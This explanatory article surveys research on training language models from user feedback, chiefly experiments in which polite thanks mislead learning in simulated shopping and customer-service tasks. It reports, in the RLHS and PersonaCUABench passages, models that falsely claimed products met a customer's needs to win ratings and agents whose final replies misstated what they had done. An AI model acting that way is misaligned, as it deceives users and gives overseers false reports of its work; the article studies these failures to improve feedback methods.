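Most runs took place in WebShop, a simulated online shop with 1,000 products. The model, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 with 0.6 billion weights, received 30 shopping requests a day and had up to 15 steps to search the shop and buy something suitable. A simulated user then reacted. Each accepted attempt became a lesson, and nightly training made the model more likely to repeat it. The training also replayed recent lessons, so an accepted mistake could affect the model for many nights.

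In regular exams, the model handled 50 requests it never trained on. The exam score, from 0 to 100, measured how well its purchases matched the requests. Before training, the score averaged about 13, mainly because the model usually ran out of steps without buying anything.

The first experiment compared four judges over 14 days, with five runs per judge and five more without training. One of the self-judged runs crashed.

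| Who chose the lessons | What the judge could see | Average score on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| The true outcome | WebShop's own score for the purchase | 63 |
| The user's stated verdict | Whether the user meant praise, complaint or neither | 42 |
| The model itself | Its own steps and what it bought | 27 |
| The model itself, with the user's words | The same, plus what the user said | 23 |
| Nobody (no training) | – | 14 |

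The true outcome is an oracle that accepted any purchase that earned at least half marks. The stated verdict is also idealized, because the simulation supplied this judge with the kind of reaction the user had chosen, so it could never misread one. Later experiments added a fifth judge, a separate model that reads the user's reaction and can abstain when it is unclear.

### How self-judging improved and then decayed

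At first, the models that judged themselves improved almost as fast as the oracle runs. By day 7 they averaged 55 without the user's words and 45 with them, compared with 62 for the oracle runs. By day 14 all nine of these runs had fallen below their day-7 scores.

Kongsilp ran five models that judged themselves using the user's words for a full year to see whether the decline would pass. Their average peaked at 52 around day 6, returned to its starting level of 15 by day 14 and ended the year at 5, with three of the five models at zero. A single oracle run stayed between 55 and 64 from day 14 onwards. None of four designs for the part of the model that training changes prevented the decline, including two that froze earlier learning.

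Bad lessons are a likely cause, since 17% to 47% of the lessons in self-judged runs were failed attempts. But that share was only weakly related to how well those runs did. The comparison with the oracle is also flawed, because the oracle runs had no retries. Under every other judge, the model retried each rejected attempt once and also trained on the successful retries, which may account for part of the gap.

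The oracle runs mostly learned to finish a purchase, which is a very simple skill. By day 14 they bought something on 99% of exam requests, up from 19%, but their purchases matched the requests no better than before. A few examples can teach this skill, which helps explain how three of the five stated-verdict runs reached 54 or more with at most seven lessons in two weeks, though the other two stayed at 14 and 19. A subtler skill might take longer to learn and perhaps also to lose.

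### Mistaking polite resignation for approval

The separate reader was another 0.6-billion-weight model. Kongsilp trained it on reactions from other conversations and then froze it, so the shopping model could not influence its own grading. The reader received the original request, the user's words and what the user did next, such as leaving or repeating the request, but not the purchase. If it classed a reaction as unclear, the shopping model learned nothing from that attempt.

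A first version did fairly well with a simulated user who reacted plainly, and four of its five runs ended between 34 and 59. Kongsilp then made the user more lifelike. When the model bought nothing, this user gave up half the time, often with thanks. Once, after the model failed to buy a pair of men's loafers, the user wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left. The second version of the reader gave this reaction the top score, with a confidence of 0.92.

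Three of the five runs with this reader learned from one to three such farewells on the first night. Their scores fell to between 0 and 3 the next day and never recovered, because a model that has stopped buying can produce only failures, and the user answers some of these with another polite goodbye. The other two runs reached 55 and 57, close to the oracle's 62.

A larger reader might make the same mistake. Kongsilp used a 32-billion-parameter model to label the reader's training data and to write reactions of known types. When the model later labelled the reactions it had written, it mislabelled half of the politely unhappy ones and half of the sarcastic ones as approval.

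### A reader that waits for a clear verdict

The third version of the reader first checks whether the reaction is a clear verdict on the result. Thanks for the effort, sarcasm, reluctant acceptance, silence and moving on to another request do not count. The reader classifies the verdict as good or bad only if it is clear.

On recorded reactions, the third version wrongly counted 1.0% of farewells and polite complaints as success, compared with 15.8% for the second. It also recognised less of the real approval, accepting 59% of plain remarks such as "ok, thanks" instead of 70%. These figures may be too favourable, because Kongsilp designed the third version after seeing the second one fail, and its labelling guide included an example almost identical to the loafers farewell.

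Four of the five runs with the stricter reader scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, compared with 63 for the oracle. Their scores then fell to between 36 and 44 on day 30 and between 9 and 22 on day 60, no better than self-judging. The fifth run collapsed after learning from a single farewell on the first night.

Failures still made up only 2% to 10% of their lessons, but there were few lessons. The model learned from about two attempts a day, compared with 20 or 21 in the oracle runs, because only 10% to 13% of its good attempts became lessons. The shortage of lessons is an obvious possible cause, although runs in an earlier experiment held their gains for two weeks on even fewer. Kongsilp suggests testing this explanation with an oracle limited to two lessons a day.

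### How a 3% error rate can spoil half the lessons

The stricter reader's settings let it accept at most 3% of the reactions it should have refused. The effect of this seemingly cautious limit depends on how many failures there are and how many successes the reader accepts.

On an illustrative day early in a run, 24 of 30 attempts fail and 6 succeed. The reader wrongly accepts 3% of failures, or 0.72 on average. If it also accepted all six successes, failures would make up 11% of the lessons. But if only 12% of successes get a clear verdict that the reader accepts, the six successes also produce an average of 0.72 lessons, and half of what the model learns is wrong. This happens because the reader is four times as likely to accept a success as a failure, but failures are four times as common.

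| Point in the run | Failures × 3% | Successes × 12% | Failures among the lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early: 24 failures, 6 successes | 0.72 | 0.72 | 50% |
| After learning: 10 failures, 20 successes | 0.30 | 2.40 | 11% |
| After a collapse: 30 failures, no successes | 0.90 | 0 | 100% |

The reader's error rate would have to be below about 0.33% to keep failures below 10% of the lessons on the early day. To choose a safe error rate, a team therefore needs to estimate how many true lessons will accompany the false ones.

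The first night is especially risky because there are no earlier lessons to outweigh a bad one. With 24 failures and a 3% chance of wrongly accepting each, the chance of accepting at least one is 52%. Of the 20 WebShop runs that used some version of the reader, seven learned from a failure on the first night, and six of those ended between 0 and 3. Of the other thirteen, one learned nothing and ended at 6, and the rest ended at 28 or higher. Starting with a few dozen verified examples might protect a new model, though Kongsilp did not try this.

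Across 97 runs of 14 days, the share of failures among a run's lessons had a rank correlation of −0.81 with its final score (−0.61 without the oracle runs), where −1 would mean that a larger share of failures always went with a lower score. This correlation is partly circular, because a run that has already collapsed has only failures to learn from, as the last row of the table shows. The first-night comparison is better evidence that bad lessons cause the collapse, because every run started from about the same level.

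### Thanks from customers who could not check

WebShop's simulated user always knew whether the purchase was right. To remove that advantage, Kongsilp used τ²-bench, a test in which the model works as a customer-service agent and changes bookings or orders in a database. Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the customer, who could see the conversation but not the database. The stricter reader judged each conversation by the customer's final words.

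The system correctly interpreted the customers' thanks as sincere, but 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures. One customer asked the agent to cancel all their upcoming flights and called the result perfect, although the agent had not completed the task. Over 30 days, a model with 1.7 billion parameters went from completing 23% of its exam tasks to completing 4%.

False thanks can't explain the whole decline, because the oracle runs also fell, to 13%. All their lessons were correct, but about three-quarters came from airline tasks, where the small models succeeded most often. These runs did better on airline tasks and much worse on telephone support, which they never practised. The choice of judge made the clearest difference on airline tasks, where every oracle run ended at 35% and the runs that learned from customers' reactions averaged 2%. There were only three runs of each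 kind, and no runs without training for comparison.

Customers' approval was evidence of success in retail tasks but of failure in airline tasks. In retail conversations recorded before any training, the reader found approval after 50% of successes and 6% of failures, a likelihood ratio of about 8. In airline conversations, it found approval after 6% of successes and 30% of failures, a ratio of 0.2. If 25% of airline tasks succeed, a task followed by approval has only a 6% chance of being a success. Some airline tasks succeed only when the agent refuses a request that breaks the rules, and customers are probably more grateful when it wrongly agrees.

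*GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) found a similar problem with human raters. Three people rated 150 conversations from the same benchmark without knowing whether the agent had succeeded. Of the conversations they rated satisfactory, 57.5% had failed, compared with 57.3% of the whole sample, so their satisfaction was no evidence of success. A model judge that could see the agent's actions and the customer's goal did better on a larger set of conversations, where 20% of those it accepted had failed, compared with 40% of the whole set. The raters were reading transcripts, and a real customer might look more carefully at a booking they had paid for.

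Agents can also mislead users about what they have done. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate computers for simulated users. The agent's final reply did not match the real outcome in 45% of failures of one kind and 26% of the other kind examined.

### Waiting until the user knows the outcome

One remedy is to ask for feedback later. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained a small Llama model to advise simulated shoppers, who could not see the products' specifications. When the shoppers rated the advice immediately, training raised their ratings but lowered the real value of their purchases, until the shoppers would have been better off buying nothing. In one example, the trained model claimed that two products had the 8K resolution the customer wanted, when neither did.

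When the shoppers instead learned how their purchase had turned out before rating the advice, ratings and real value rose together. These results came from a simulation, but the model trained on the later ratings also did better in a study with human participants.

A travel company could similarly ask for a rating after the flight instead of at the end of the chat. Kongsilp suggests learning from later behaviour such as returns and cancellations, as Cursor learns from whether programmers keep its edits. Politeness doesn't distort these signals, but they arrive late, and people also return things for reasons unrelated to the advice.

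Even yes-or-no feedback can teach a model a lot if it is reliable. In the simulated bank described earlier, Tablan and colleagues also tried telling their agent only whether the final state of the database was correct. The agent had to write its own lessons, and after a failure it recorded only what to avoid, because it did not know the right answer. This feedback raised the success rate of Mistral Large, an open model, to 1.6 times its original level, compared with 2.6 times when the model also received the correct actions.

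### Complaints the model could not have supplied

Much of the trouble so far came from approval. Don-Yehiya and colleagues removed praise from their data, studied only complaints and corrections, and got far more encouraging results. They tested complaints from real conversations as well as the planted errors. Showing the models the user's complaint raised the larger model's success rate at fixing the problem from 70% to 89%, and the smaller model's from 26% to 53%. These figures are less certain than those for planted errors because they depend on the unreliable automatic check mentioned earlier.

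Less detailed complaints helped too. On planted errors, a full explanation raised the smaller model's success rate by more than 30 percentage points, a description of the problem without the fix raised it by 17, and saying only that the answer was wrong raised it by 10.

The researchers also had to separate complaints that applied to everyone from those that applied only to the person complaining. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan, the complaint is useful for helping that person but should not change the recipe for everyone. Another model classified only 47.9% of the real complaints as ones that would improve the answer for anyone who asked the same question. On a phone with one user, many of the other complaints would also be worth keeping.

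Earlier results were less encouraging. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) had a strong model rewrite answers that users had complained about, either using the complaint or working from the original question alone. A reward model scored the version that used the complaint higher in only 19% of comparisons, or 48% when the reward model was also given the complaint.

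Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that such judges undervalue the fixes. Without feedback, a model more often improves an answer's style, which a judge easily detects, and leaves the real error in place. They also found that a model judges fixes less accurately when it can't solve the problem alone. One model recognised the correct fix 87.7% of the time on problems it could solve itself, and 72.2% of the time on problems where it needed the user's help.

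Judges' blind spots may explain only part of the earlier result. Some complaints add a request that was not in the original question, so a judge who can't see the complaint has good reason to prefer an answer to the original. Training on the rewritten answers also gave mixed results, improving scores on a test of short questions but not on one with longer, more complex requests.

Liu and colleagues found another reason to be careful with praise. In one of their two collections of conversations, many of the prompts that led to praise were attempts to get harmful content, and users praised the model to encourage it. These users could already see what they had received, so checking the outcome would not make their approval something the system should learn from.

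### User-style and reviewer-style comments

Ordinary users also write less precisely than experts. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback without Scalar Rewards*, measured how much this hurts learning. They trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen model on mathematics problems, using comments instead of scores. Given a question and a comment, the model learned to produce the kind of answer that had earned that comment. In use, it received a favourable comment before answering and produced an answer to match.

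This method can learn from failures without imitating them, as long as the comments describe them truthfully. On one mathematics test, the trained model answered correctly 68.5% of the time when the comment described a clear and accurate answer, and 17.1% of the time when the comment described an incoherent one.

GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, wrote two kinds of comment. User-style comments were casual and subjective, such as "I am confused. There seems to be a mistake in your solution." Reviewer-style comments gave an overall judgement of correctness, reasoning and clarity. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics tests.

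| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 27.0% |
| User-style comments | 32.8% |
| Reviewer-style comments | 35.3% |

User-style comments gave a gain of 5.8 points, about 70% of the 8.3 points from reviewer-style comments. The 2.5-point difference is about as large as the effect of some technical settings, such as halving the training batch, which changed accuracy by 2.4 points.

The comments were also much better informed than a real user's might be. GPT-5-nano had the correct final answer when it wrote both kinds in a single response. One of its simulated users remarks that the answer "matches the number I was expecting". Luo and colleagues assume that comments are not deceptive, and their experiment shows the harm from vague wording when the commenter knows the answer, but not what happens when the commenter is wrong.

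### Why the three results can all hold

Kongsilp used approval to choose whole attempts for a model to imitate, so the model also learned any faults the user missed. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used complaints to revise one answer at a time. A complaint is usually about something the user noticed, while thanks may only mean that the user noticed nothing wrong. A user can therefore be a good source of corrections but a poor judge of whether the whole task succeeded.

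Mistakes also carry over in nightly training, where a bad lesson changes the model that produces the next day's attempts. A bad revision spoils only one answer, because the next conversation starts with the same model. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect complaints to be valuable for training too, but they did not test this, and nobody in these studies trained a model for months on complaints from users who could check the result.

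All of Kongsilp's users were simulated, and real people may be more or less polite, or give clear verdicts more often. The models were also tiny by 2026 standards. A stronger model fails less often, so a smaller share of the lessons from the same reader would be failures. If 27 of 30 attempts succeed, and the reader accepts 12% of successes and 3% of failures, fewer than 3% of the lessons are failures. This depends on users being able to tell success from failure. If they are equally likely to say thanks either way, 10% of the lessons will be failures, the same as the model's own failure rate, and the model will have learned nothing from its user about which attempts to repeat.
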